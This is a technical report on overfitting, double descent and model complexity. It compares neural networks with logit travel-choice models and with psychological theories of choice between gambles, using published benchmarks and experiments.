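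More data also moves the peak towards larger networks, so it can hurt a network of fixed size. Nakkiran and colleagues trained Transformers to translate German into English on 4,000 and on 18,000 samples. Most sizes did better with the larger sample, but some did worse. A network that can easily fit 4,000 samples may only just fit 18,000. For the image networks, four times as much data made no difference over a range of sizes. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) uses large-sample theorems to prove the effect for linear models.

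All of this harm occurred in networks trained to completion. When Nakkiran and colleagues stopped each run at its best point, they found no case in which more data hurt, although one image network still showed double descent as its width grew. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. An analyst who chooses the stopping point and regularisation afresh for each sample size is therefore unlikely to see double descent. A learning curve measured with fixed settings could still have a bump that is a poor guide to the error at the next, larger sample size.

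### Fitting noise without much harm

A model past the peak can still predict poorly. With 1,000 observations and 100,000 inputs of equal variance, Nakkiran's formula gives an excess error of 0.99. Noise adds almost nothing to this error, but the sample covers only one per cent of the directions, so the model learns almost none of the signal.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the smallest perfect fit predicts almost as well as the true coefficients. The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. Let λ_1, λ_2 and so on be these variances in descending order, and define two "effective ranks" of the directions after the k-th:

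r_k = (sum of λ_i for i > k) ÷ λ_(k+1)

R_k = (sum of λ_i for i > k)² ÷ (sum of λ_i² for i > k)

Both equal the number of remaining directions if those all have the same variance. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. When k* is small compared with n, the noise adds an excess error of order

σ²·(k*/n + n/R_k*)

The model estimates k* strong directions in the ordinary way, each adding about 1/n to the error, and spreads the remaining noise over the weak directions. Overfitting is benign if k* is much smaller than n, R_k* is much larger than n, and the total variance divided by λ_1 is small compared with n.

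Suppose there are 1,000 observations, 10 directions with variance 1 and 100,000 with variance 0.0001. Then k* is 10 for any moderate constant, R_k* is 100,000, and the noise adds about σ²·(0.01 + 0.01). Each observation has a weak component of squared length 10 that is nearly at right angles to those of the other observations. The model can fit an observation's noise along this component with little effect on other predictions, because a new case's weak component is also nearly at right angles to it. In the strong directions, the result is close to ridge regression with a penalty of 10. This shrinks the coefficients by only about one per cent, because the total squared input in each strong direction is 1,000.

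These conditions are restrictive when there are infinitely many directions. If λ_k falls as a power of k times a power of log k, overfitting is benign only if the exponent of k is exactly −1 and the logarithmic factor makes the sum of the λ_k finite. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve when the number of directions is finite but much larger than the sample size.

Bartlett and colleagues do not claim that their theorem covers deep networks. Very wide networks behave approximately like linear models, but their features break the theorem's independence assumption. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that the outcome can also be very different for Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs, for example when training minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients instead of their squared length.

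### A large family with a preference for simple functions

When many functions fit the sample perfectly, they all have the same sample loss. *Deep learning* (2021), a review by statisticians, suggests that the training algorithm's bias determines which of them it finds. This is called implicit inductive bias, and gradient descent's tendency towards short coefficient vectors is an example. Weight decay adds a similar bias explicitly, by penalising large weights.

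The optimiser may not be the main source of deep networks' bias toward simple solutions. Wilson cites an experiment in which gradient descent on the full dataset did nearly as well as training on the usual random batches. In another, researchers drew random weights until they found networks with low training loss, and those networks also predicted competitively. Wilson argues that simple solutions occupy much more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, and that adding weights increases the disparity, but still considers it an open question why larger models prefer simple solutions more strongly.

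Wilson's broader argument is that analysts do not need to restrict a model family to avoid overfitting. They can use a very flexible family with a soft inductive bias, which prefers some functions without ruling out the others. A polynomial of high order is an example. Training minimises

data misfit + Σ γ^j·w_j², with γ greater than 1

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j. High powers are expensive, so the fit uses them only when the data justify it. Wilson compared polynomials of order 2, order 15 and order 15 with a penalty of this kind on three problems of different complexity, averaging over 100 fits. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the others at every sample size. Its approximation error was that of the large family, but on small samples it did not pay the large family's full estimation error.

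A bound for countable families makes this precise. Before seeing the data, assign each function h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ sample loss of h + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ))/(2n))

A bound that gives greater weight to functions that compress into fewer bits does not depend on the size of the family. With 50,000 observations and δ = 0.05, it limits the error of a network that compresses to one kilobyte to 24 percentage points above its training error. For a million weights stored uncompressed at 32 bits each, the bound allows a gap of about 15, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Wilson reports a bound of this general type that guarantees an error below 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

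The bound also limits the estimation error. The trained function f has a sample loss no higher than that of g, the best function in the family. The sample loss of g is close to R(g) because g does not depend on the sample. So if f is simple enough for the square root in the bound to be small, R(f) cannot be far above R(g).

All this depends on the preference matching the data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that giving every function in a finite family equal weight yields the textbook bound, which grows with the size of the family. The bound improves only when a function with a high weight fits the data. Wilson's polynomial also depends on the preference chosen. A well-known textbook penalises all coefficients equally and finds that an intermediate order is best, which Wilson attributes to a bad prior.

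If a penalty reduced the flexible journey model's estimation error from that of a 2,000-parameter model to that of a 200-parameter model, without adding any other error, the crossover would fall from 49,500 to 4,500 journeys. A hand-specified model with exactly the right form would still have only a tenth of the flexible model's excess error.

### When overfitting does harm

The clearest failures occur near the threshold when the data are noisy. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained image networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with some or all of the labels random. At each width they compared eight ordinary networks with an approximate Bayesian average, which combines the predictions of many networks that are plausible given the data. With 20 per cent random labels, only the ordinary networks' loss had a pronounced peak.

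With entirely random labels, the best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.303 (the natural logarithm of 10). Every network in the family can make this prediction, so there is no approximation error. Near the threshold, the average prediction had a loss of 2.303. The ordinary networks had fitted the noise and gave high probabilities to wrong labels, so their mean loss was 8.659, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of about 1 in 5,800.

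Cheng and Spiegel also bound the excess loss by a sum of terms. One is the unavoidable loss from not knowing the parameters. This term cannot shrink as the family grows, so it cannot produce a second descent. Another is the added loss from using a single best-fitting network instead of the average, and the experiment suggests that this is a major contributor to the peak. The evidence is indirect because the average is only approximate, though longer runs changed its loss by at most 0.019 at the widths they checked. Averaging ordinary networks is a remedy that needs less computation, but it took at least 32 of them to remove the rise between two widths near the peak with 20 per cent random labels. With entirely random labels, 16 were not enough.

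Harmful overfitting also occurs in models other than classifiers. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies it in models that generate images by removing noise step by step.

### Measuring complexity without counting parameters

These results are consistent with the decomposition of excess error, which is an identity and holds for any number of parameters. But the estimation error depends on which of the many perfect fits training returns, and you cannot tell which one from the parameter count. Nakkiran's linear model has 1,000 parameters in every row of the table, yet its estimation error falls, rises and falls again.

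One alternative is effective dimensionality, which Wilson uses to explain double descent. It measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction around the fitted weights. If the curvatures are c_1, c_2 and so on, and α is a chosen constant, it equals

Σ c_i/(c_i + α)

A direction whose curvature c_i is far above α counts as nearly one parameter, and a direction whose curvature is far below α counts as almost none. With α = 1, a model with 10 directions of curvature 100 and 10,000 of curvature 0.001 has 10,010 parameters but an effective dimensionality of about 20. In an image network that Wilson describes, the effective dimensionality rose up to the threshold and then fell along with the test error.

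*Flatness After All?* (2025) tested a similar count on small networks trained with 5,000 to 20,000 images. The count's rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with the gap between training and test performance was 0.84, so it ordered about 92 per cent of pairs of networks correctly if there were no ties. However, *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) points out that rescaling a network's weights can change the curvature without changing any prediction. It proposes estimating the length of the shortest program that would produce the network. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) instead measures how well a smaller network can learn to imitate the trained one, and finds that this can differ between networks with the same number of parameters.

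Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, measure a network's complexity using only its predictions. They flip a few of the yes-or-no outcomes in the training data, refit the network and record how much the fitted values change in response. The sum of this sensitivity over all observations is the generalised degrees of freedom, which for ordinary linear regression equals the number of parameters. They compared it with an estimate based on the drop in fit between training data and held-out data. The two agreed only when the network adequately described the process that generated the data. When the network was misspecified, the held-out estimate became less stable, so an analyst could mistake approximation error for complexity.

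Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, distinguish a model's complexity from that of the function it has learned, since a complex model can always produce a simple function. For each input, they compute a vector of how sensitive the prediction is to each weight. Their measure is 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the vectors for two random inputs. It is 0 if the vectors all point the same way, because the model then has to change all its predictions together, and it approaches 1 if they are mostly at right angles. For models with fixed features, the measure does not depend on the sample size. Two existing versions of the effective number of parameters do depend on it, and in linear regression both peak when the number of parameters equals the number of observations. Allerbo and Schön point out that these versions are implicitly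 defined through the test error, so their peak cannot independently explain the peak in that error.

Measures that describe the learned function better capture what determines estimation error, but they require a trained network. An analyst can compute them for a network trained on a pilot sample, though effective complexity may change as the sample grows and the network fits more detail.

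## Networks against logit models of travel choice

No theorem or complexity measure can yet predict the sample size at which a flexible model starts to outperform a hand-specified one on a real task, so researchers have to train both on larger and larger samples and compare them. Travel choice suits this test because transport planners have refined hand-specified models of it for decades, and their surveys range from a few hundred trips to several hundred thousand.

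### The logit model as a small network

The usual hand-specified model is the logit. Suppose a commuter chooses between a car (alternative 1) and a bus (alternative 0). Each alternative has a utility, which is the sum of a part V that depends on recorded variables and a random part, and the commuter takes the one with the higher utility. If the random parts are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then

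P(car) = 1/(1 + e^(−(V_1 − V_0)))

In a linear logit, V is a weighted sum of the inputs. If each minute of travel lowers V by 0.05 and the bus takes 20 minutes longer, V_1 − V_0 is 1 and the commuter drives with probability 0.73. If the bus takes 40 minutes longer, the probability is 0.88. If each dollar of cost lowers V by 0.25, the coefficients imply that saving a minute is worth 20 cents to the commuter. With more than two alternatives, the model becomes the multinomial logit, in which the probability of alternative k is e^(V_k) divided by the sum of e^(V_j) over all alternatives.

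Machine-learning researchers call the logit formula the softmax function, and most classification networks end with it. Unlike a logit model, a network computes the utility V through hidden layers. In a paper on the economic interpretation of networks, Wang and colleagues therefore describe the multinomial logit as a network with no hidden layers. *DeepLogit*, a 2025 paper on route choice, describes how to implement one using a single linear filter to hold the coefficients.

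A deep ReLU network can also represent the linear logit exactly. Let u be the logit's value of V_1 − V_0. One unit in the first hidden layer can output u when u is positive and zero otherwise, and a second unit can do the same for −u. Later layers can copy both outputs unchanged, because neither is negative, and the output layer can subtract the second from the first to recover u. The network's approximation error therefore cannot exceed the linear logit's, although its estimation error may be larger.

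### Three simulations

In the 2019 study that withheld variables from a network, Wang and colleagues compared a linear logit with a network of five layers of 100 units each. They used 20 or 50 inputs and samples ranging from 100 to 1 million observations. With 20 inputs, the logit has 21 parameters, including a constant, and the network has about 42,600.

The comparison of networks with logit models uses two losses. The prediction loss is the share of choices that a model predicts wrongly. The interpretation loss is the average squared gap between the estimated and the true choice probabilities. Planners care about these probabilities because they use them to calculate market shares, the response of demand to a fare increase and the value of travel time.

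In the simplest simulation, the logit was the correct model. The true V_1 − V_0 was a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs, with random weights of +1 or −1. Both models can represent this function, so all of their excess error was estimation error. Both came close to the minimum possible loss with about 10,000 observations. The logit did better, but the network's error fell almost as fast. The network learned a linear V_1 − V_0, although its form allowed almost any shape.

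Wang and colleagues then added the square of every input to the true utility. The logit levelled off well above the minimum after about 1,000 observations. The network outperformed the logit even on fairly small samples and kept improving until it reached the minimum at 100,000 to 1 million observations.

This early lead partly reflects how badly misspecified the logit was. If the inputs are independent with variance 1 and all the weights are again +1 or −1, each linear term contributes 1 to the variance of V_1 − V_0 and each squared term contributes 2. The squared terms account for two thirds of the variation in utility, and a linear model can capture none of it because the squares are uncorrelated with the inputs. With a milder misspecification, the network would have needed a larger sample to overtake the logit.

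The same network architecture needed 10 to 100 times as much data here as in the linear simulation. Its estimation error therefore depended on the function it had to learn as well as on its capacity.

The last simulation withheld some inputs from both models and added products of pairs of inputs to the true utility. Neither model reached the minimum for the full set of inputs, but the network levelled off below the logit. With 10,000 to 100,000 observations, the network closely followed the bell-shaped relationship between an observed input and the choice probability.

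### Capacity and the observed estimation error

Wang and colleagues estimate the VC dimension of their network at about 3 million. The VC bound on its estimation error is about 17 at 10,000 observations and still 1.7 at a million, so the bound is uninformative at every sample size they used. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 300 million observations. In the linear simulation, the actual estimation error was already small at 10,000 observations.

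They also plotted a bound based on the size of the weights, which was much tighter but still loose compared with the simulated errors. Rules of thumb that count weights also overestimate how much data is needed. *AllotNet* (2026) cites a rule of at least 50 observations per weight, which would require about 2.1 million observations for this network.

The quadratic simulation is less reassuring, because the network needed 100,000 observations or more to get close to the minimum, and most travel surveys are smaller than that. A small estimation error when the true relationship is linear is weak evidence that the error will also be small when the relationship is complicated.

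### The 2017 US travel survey

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 2017 US National Household Travel Survey, which covers about 780,000 trips. They set aside 10 per cent of the data for testing, trained both models on samples of 100 to 500,000 trips, and predicted the mode and purpose of each trip from 20 or 50 inputs.

The logit performed better than the network at around 1,000 trips, but stopped improving at about that sample size. Above 10,000 trips the network performed better, and its error was still falling at 500,000. Wang and colleagues conclude that a network needs at least 10,000 observations to outperform a logit in typical travel analysis, but add that careful regularisation could make networks useful on smaller samples.

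The survey cannot show how much of each model's error is approximation error. Calculating that requires R(b), the loss of the best possible predictor, which depends on the true probabilities behind commuters' choices, and nobody knows these for real commuters. In a simulation, the researchers choose the probabilities, so they can compute R(b) and then generate enough data to see where each learning curve levels off.

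Approximation error and estimation error can still be partly separated for the logit. The level at which its loss curve flattens estimates the loss of the best linear logit, so its estimation error at 100 trips is roughly its loss there minus that level. The difference between that level and the network's lower loss is a lower limit on the logit's approximation error, because the best possible predictor is at least as good as the network. The network's own error cannot be separated even this far, because its curve had not flattened. Its remaining error could be mostly estimation error or mostly irreducible.

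### Whether the contest was fair

An expert who suspected that travel time had a curved effect would add its square to the logit. In the quadratic simulation with 20 inputs, a logit with all the squares has 41 parameters and no approximation error. Since estimation error is roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by n, this logit would need about twice as much data as the linear logit needed in the linear simulation, which is at most about 20,000 observations. The network needed 100,000 to 1 million. A logit with every square and every product of two inputs would still have only 231 parameters for 20 inputs and 1,326 for 50.

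Wang and colleagues defend their use of a linear logit by arguing that a network can also take any term an expert devises as an input. This is a good argument about approximation error. But if both models receive the right terms, the comparison is the same as in the linear simulation, and the logit has the smaller estimation error. The network's large lead in the quadratic simulation is over a logit that omits the squared terms.

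The same doubt applies to the survey. In the network's estimates, the probability of driving rose with distance but flattened out on longer trips, while the logit's curve was nearly straight. Planners often use the logarithm of a variable to capture such flattening, and replacing distance with its logarithm adds no parameters. That change would probably have lowered the level at which the logit stopped improving and moved the crossover above 10,000.

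Wang and colleagues used the same depth, width and mild regularisation for 100 trips as for 500,000, which put the network at a disadvantage. In their paper on economic interpretation, they describe network results as highly sensitive to such settings and treat choosing them as a way of balancing approximation error against estimation error. A smaller or more heavily regularised network would probably have done better on 1,000 trips, which would move the crossover below 10,000.

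Another problem is that trips in the test data can match trips in the training data. Members of a household often travel together, and commuters usually go home the way they came. *New perspectives on the performance of machine learning classifiers* (Hillel, 2020) examined studies that had divided their data trip by trip, which could split a household's matching trips between the two sets. In a six-week travel diary, 92 per cent of trips had at least one match with the same mode. A flexible model can learn to recognise the household and repeat its choice, which a linear model has little ability to do.

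The effect on published results was large. One of the studies, of a Dutch travel diary, had reported 91.4 per cent accuracy for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 56.1 per cent for logistic regression. When Hillel kept each person's or household's trips together, flexible models had only a slight advantage, far smaller than in the original studies.

Wang and colleagues do not state whether they kept each household's trips together when they split the US survey into training and test samples. The survey has about seven trips per household. If they split it by trip, the chance that a test trip from an average-sized household had at least one of the household's other six trips in the training sample is under 1 per cent with 1,000 training trips and over 99 per cent with 500,000. This leakage would therefore grow with the training sample and could account for part of the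 network's continuing improvement.

### Restricting the network's connections

Experts can also build their knowledge into the network. In a fully connected network, the utility of the bus can depend on the price of parking a car. In 2020 Wang and colleagues designed a network in which the utility of each alternative depends only on its own attributes and the traveller's characteristics, as in a standard logit. Each alternative has its own subnetwork, and a softmax converts the resulting utilities into choice probabilities.

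This design imposes the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a commuter is twice as likely to drive as to take the bus, a cheaper train lowers both probabilities but leaves their ratio at two to one. This property may be false, for example if most of the new train passengers used to take the bus. The restricted network can therefore have a larger approximation error than the fully connected one, but a smaller estimation error.

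With ten layers of about 600 units, the fully connected network has about 3 million parameters and the restricted one has 0.5 million. The restriction reduces the norm-based bound by a much larger factor. With K alternatives, the restricted network keeps only one in K of the possible weights in each layer. If no weight can exceed a given size, the limit on each layer's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) shrinks by a factor of √K. The bound multiplies the norms of all D layers, so it shrinks by a factor of K^(D/2), which is 3,125 for five alternatives and ten layers.

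Wang and colleagues tested both designs on 8,418 answers from a Singapore survey, in which people chose between five travel modes in hypothetical situations, and on 2,929 choices between two trains. They trained 50 networks of each design with random settings. The table gives the average accuracy of the ten best networks of each design and the accuracy of two simpler methods.

| Accuracy on test data | Singapore, five modes | Two trains |
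|---|---|---|
| Alternative-specific network | 60.4% | 71.2% |
| Fully connected network | 57.6% | 70.7% |
| Multinomial logit | 51.2% | 67.9% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 57.9% | 57.7% |

The restriction raised accuracy by nearly 3 percentage points in the Singapore data and by half a point in the train data. Ordinary penalties on weight size did not improve accuracy in the Singapore data. The restricted network also became much more accurate there when Wang and colleagues increased its depth from one layer to three. They infer that the logit loses more accuracy from assuming linear utilities than from assuming the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

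Both samples are smaller than the 10,000 observations that the US survey suggested, yet even the fully connected networks did better than the logit. Searching over settings probably helped, as the argument about fixed settings implies. But picking the best of 50 networks also favours those that scored well by chance. The test set has about 490 train choices, and accuracy on them typically varies by 2 points by chance alone, so the lead of about 3 points is not strong evidence.

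The Singapore result raises the question of leakage again. The nearest-neighbour method, which copies the majority choice of the three most similar cases, was 10 points worse than the logit on the data about trains but nearly 7 points better in Singapore, possibly because the most similar cases were often other answers from the same person. A later version of the Singapore data has 11,613 answers from 2,003 people, almost six each, and Wang and colleagues do not mention keeping each person's answers together when splitting the data. If so, part of the networks' lead over the logit also comes from leakage. Leakage is less likely to explain the gap between the two network designs, because both could benefit from it.

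### A benchmark of 105 models

A single network and a single logit can't represent all the models in use. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing hundreds of machine learning and discrete choice models*, compared 105 models from 12 families on the US survey, a London survey and the Singapore survey. They predicted travel mode, trip purpose and car ownership, using samples of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They ran five rounds of training and testing for each combination they completed, for a total of 6,970 experiments.

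*Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the benchmark, lists accuracy by sample size. The nested logit in the table relaxes the assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives by grouping similar travel modes.

| Average accuracy | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 52.7% | 55.2% | 55.8% |
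| Nested logit | 52.6% | 56.0% | 56.8% |
| Network, five layers of 200 units | 51.4% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

The network is slightly behind both logits at 1,000 and well ahead at 10,000, so it overtakes them somewhere between those sizes. The averages in the last column exclude Singapore because its survey is too small, so comparisons within a column are safer than those along a row.

In the same benchmark, a much smaller network with one hidden layer had an accuracy of 57.2 per cent with 1,000 observations, so a network of a suitable size was already ahead of the logits. But a logistic regression with a ridge penalty was ahead of the five-layer network with 10,000 observations (60.5 per cent) and practically level with it with 100,000 (62.5 per cent).

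Logistic regression uses the same formula as the multinomial logit and is just as linear in its inputs, so linearity alone cannot explain the multinomial logit's deficit of nearly 7 points at 100,000 observations. The two models may differ in which variables enter which utility, in the penalty and in the software that fits them. The five-layer network overtakes logistic regression at close to 100,000 observations, at least ten times as many as it needs to overtake the multinomial logit.

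The benchmark also used simple versions of the choice models. The researchers left out quadratic terms because doubling the inputs from 50 to 100 would have made these models too slow to fit. They expected such terms to change the accuracies more than the ranking, but did not test this. They could train the mixed logit, in which coefficients vary randomly between people, on only 1,000 observations and with only the constants random, because training on 10,000 took more than ten hours. Two boosting methods, which add up many weak models such as small decision trees, ranked first and second at every sample size, ahead of the networks.

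For the final version, Wang and colleagues treated the results as a tournament. They gave each family of models a strength and used a logit model for the probability that one beats another, which is e^(its strength) divided by the sum of e^(strength) for the two. They fitted this model once to their own experiments and once to 136 experiments from 35 published studies.

After adjustment for dataset and sample size, networks had a strength of 0.92 relative to choice models in the published studies and 0.48 in the new experiments. At these strengths, networks would win 72 and 62 per cent of otherwise equal comparisons, though the second figure is not statistically distinguishable from 50 per cent. The strength of boosting fell from 1.91 in the published studies to 0.22 in the experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers or journals may prefer results in which machine learning wins.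 In their list of the 35 studies, a choice model came first only once, in a tie with a network. Networks came first on samples as small as 381 trips.

The main finding was that context explained more of the results than the type of model did. In the new experiments, adding factors such as the country, the kind of choice and the number of alternatives raised a measure of fit from 0.07 to 0.43. But these factors would cancel out in a comparison of two models on the same data, so the estimates must rely on comparisons between models on different data. The finding mostly means that some choices are easier to predict than others, which does not help an analyst choose a model for a single dataset.

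### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have corrected some of these weaknesses. In *RUM-NN*, Bagheri, Ghasri and Barlow (2025) built a network that simulates the random parts of utility and can have either linear or non-linear utilities. The linear version matched the multinomial logit, so estimating the model as a network gave no advantage in itself. Versions with non-linear utilities or other distributions of the random parts did better on a Swiss survey and on about 81,000 London trips. This is more direct evidence of approximation error in the logit than a comparison of models fitted with different software.

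*Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025) splits its data by household, which prevents the leakage that Hillel described, and scores the predicted probabilities as well as the predicted choices. One of the networks it compares, ResLogit, adds hidden layers to a logit but has only 84 to 308 parameters, compared with 29 or 30 for the nested logit. Its estimation error should be much closer to a logit's than the error of a network with 42,600 parameters would be.

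*Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) gives the logit and the fully connected network the same variables, so neither can predict better just because it has more information. It also checks whether the proposed model's estimates make sense, for example that a higher fare never makes an alternative more attractive. A flexible model fitted to a small sample can violate this even if it predicts well on average.

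The networks' advantage may also depend on how much people differ. *A systematic comparative evaluation of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models* finds that, among simulated travellers, machine learning has a smaller lead in accuracy when tastes vary between people. Variation that the inputs do not explain is noise to any model, and more noise moves the crossover to a larger sample. On the paper's four real datasets, networks generally did best.

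Many choice datasets are still small. The New York mode-choice data in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) contain 3,277 trips after cleaning. *AllotNet*, which concerns moral choices about humanitarian aid, describes a network developed on 100 million simulated observations, but the planned study of real people will yield only several thousand comparisons per group. For datasets this small, *AllotNet* favours a Bayesian logit over a network, and it recommends fitting both and registering how they will be compared before anyone sees the results.

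## Networks against psychological theories of choice

Psychologists can design the choices they study, whereas travel surveys record whatever trips people took and miss much of what the travellers knew. In a typical experiment on risky choice, participants read the payoffs and probabilities of two gambles and pick one. A model can receive the same information, so omitted variables are less of a problem than in travel data.

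### Theories of choice between gambles

Suppose gamble A pays $16 for certain, while gamble B pays $1 with probability 0.6, $44 or $48 with probability 0.1 each, and $50 with probability 0.2. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. B's is $19.80, so someone who maximised expected value would take B, but people often don't behave this way. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* that most people turn down an even chance of winning or losing $100, although its expected value is zero, the same as not playing.

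Expected utility theory replaces each payoff x with a subjective utility u(x):

value = Σ p·u(x)

If utility is the square root of the payoff, B has a value of 3.37 and the certain $16 has a value of 4, so A is the better choice. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also replaces each probability with a decision weight π(p):

value = Σ π(p)·u(x)

The utility function can then differ between losses and gains, and small probabilities typically get weights larger than their actual values. If 0.1 is weighted as 0.15, 0.2 as 0.25 and 0.6 as 0.5, the value of B rises to 4.30 and B is again the preferred option.

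BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, has no weighting function. It predicts that a person will choose A if

(difference in estimated expected value) + (difference in sampled payoffs) + random error > 0

where both differences are A minus B. The sampled payoffs represent four biases. People may assume the worst outcome of each gamble, treat all its outcomes as equally likely, attend mainly to whether payoffs are gains or losses, or try to avoid regretting the choice straight afterwards. In the example, pessimism favours A ($16 against $1), while equal weighting favours B ($35.75 on average against $16). The signs of the payoffs make no difference because all of them are gains. Fear of regret favours A, which pays more than B 60 per cent of the time.

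### Problems, participants and choices

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), compared theories and networks on 9,831 choice problems, each a different pair of gambles. The largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300 problems. The problems come from Choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems and 242,879 human judgments, with an average of about 16 participants per problem.

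The sample size on the learning curves is the number of problems, because each problem supplies one data point, the proportion of choices that went to gamble A. Recruiting more participants for the same problems makes each proportion less noisy but adds no data points. If each person chose once and choices were evenly split, a proportion based on 16 people would have a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, and one based on 64 people would have half that. In the crossover formula for the journey models, n would be the number of problems, and the number of participants per problem would affect the noise variance.

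The finding from travel data that networks need about 10,000 observations therefore does not apply directly here. Each of those observations was one trip, while 10,000 problems here represent more than 150,000 judgments.

### Relaxing one assumption at a time

Peterson and colleagues built a series of networks, each with fewer psychological constraints than the last, trained them on about 9,000 problems and tested them on about 1,000 others. The networks that give each of the two gambles a separate value scale the difference between those values by how consistently people choose the gamble with the higher value, then use the logit formula to turn the result into a choice probability.

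The most constrained network keeps the form of expected utility theory but learns the function u from data. Like the functions theorists had proposed, the learned function flattened out for larger payoffs and treated gains and losses differently. It predicted choices better than any of their formulas and needed only about a quarter of the data, somewhat more than 2,000 problems, to do so. It correctly predicted the majority choice in 81.41 per cent of problems.

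The next network also learned the decision weights, as in prospect theory, and reached 82.33 per cent. With a fifth of the data, it outperformed every weighting formula in the comparison. Peterson and colleagues then let the value of a gamble be any function of its own payoffs and probabilities. This brought a larger improvement than the step from expected utility to prospect theory.

The last network has no psychological constraints. It receives both gambles and outputs a choice probability directly, so the content of one gamble can change how attractive the other appears. This step brought the largest improvement, raising accuracy to 84.81 per cent. The unconstrained network predicts the majority choice correctly in 34 more problems per 1,000 than learned expected utility does.

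These families are nested. If estimation error rose from one to the next, as it normally would, then each time error on the test problems fell, approximation error fell by at least as much. This is better evidence of misspecification than the travel comparisons, in which the models often differed in more than their form.

### Where the curves cross

Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern version of prospect theory, applies its weights to ranked outcomes and treats gains and losses separately. It cannot value a dominated gamble above its rival. A gamble is dominated if it is never more likely than its rival to reach any given payoff and is sometimes less likely. With as much data as the largest earlier experiments had, the learned cumulative version predicted better than the learned original, but with more data it did slightly worse. Peterson and colleagues think this explains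 the cumulative version's popularity, since no earlier experiment had enough choice problems to show the reversal.

BEAST predicted better than all the other models on small amounts of data, but the unconstrained network overtook it too as the number of problems grew. The crossover therefore lies between a few hundred problems (the size of earlier experiments) and 9,000. None of 21 other well-known theories did better than prospect theory.

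The errors that Bourgin and colleagues list for several learning methods show how much the number of training problems matters. CPC15, a dataset from a 2015 prediction competition, has at most 90 training problems, and Choices13k has about 10,400. The raw inputs are the parameters of the gambles. The middle column adds features that experts derived from BEAST.

| Mean squared error | CPC15, raw inputs | CPC15, with BEAST features | Choices13k, raw inputs |
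|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0739 | 0.0181 | 0.0103 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0715 | 0.0162 | 0.0227 |
| Kernel support vector machine | 0.0552 | 0.0101 | 0.0216 |
| Random forest | 0.0613 | 0.0087 | 0.0141 |

BEAST alone had an error of 0.0099 on CPC15. The network's error of 0.0739 means its predicted proportions were typically off by about 27 percentage points, compared with 10 for BEAST. Because the datasets differ in more than size, it is safer to compare models within a column than across columns. The network ranks last in the first column and first in the third.

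The middle column suggests that the network's inputs were not the only reason it failed. Even with features from a good theory, the network had nearly twice that theory's error, while a random forest with the same features did slightly better than the theory. With so few problems, the network's estimation error was too large to be explained by the forest's advantage from extra inputs.

Estimation error probably still mattered with a dataset of 10,400 problems. A sparse network with fewer than 10,000 weights had an error of 0.0091, compared with 0.0103 for the best ordinary network, which had about 100,000 weights. Bourgin and colleagues take this as a sign that the dataset is still small for a network. However, they searched about 20,000 combinations of settings, which favours whichever design happened to suit the validation problems.

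### The mixture of theories

The unconstrained network predicts people's choices well but does not explain them. Peterson and colleagues used it to find out what prospect theory was missing. They first let the utility of a payoff depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, which improved predictions only slightly. Letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles improved them much more, and adding the probabilities improved them a little further.

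Performance did not improve when they let both utilities and decision weights depend on everything. They suggest the reason is that this version had twice as many parameters as the unconstrained network. If so, the larger family's extra estimation error cancelled any reduction in approximation error.

Prospect theory fell furthest behind the network on problems with a dominated gamble and on those that set likely losses against high uncertainty. Peterson and colleagues therefore designed a model in which people use different strategies for different problems. The value of a gamble in this mixture of theories is

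Σ [a·u_1(x) + (1 − a)·u_2(x)]·[b·π_1(p) + (1 − b)·π_2(p)]

where two networks read both gambles and set a and b between 0 and 1. One of the fitted utility functions is symmetric and the other gives losses more weight than gains. One weighting function leaves probabilities as they are and the other exaggerates small ones. If one gamble dominates the other, the model ignores these values and predicts the same fitted probability every time.

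The mixture predicted the majority choice in 84.15 per cent of problems, close to the network's 84.81 per cent, and its squared error was slightly lower. It also needed less data to reach a given level of performance. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) gives a general explanation. If a theory assumes the same regularities that an unconstrained network would discover, the two will eventually perform similarly, but the theory does not have to learn those regularities from data. In this report's terms, the theory's assumptions remove estimation error while adding little approximation error.

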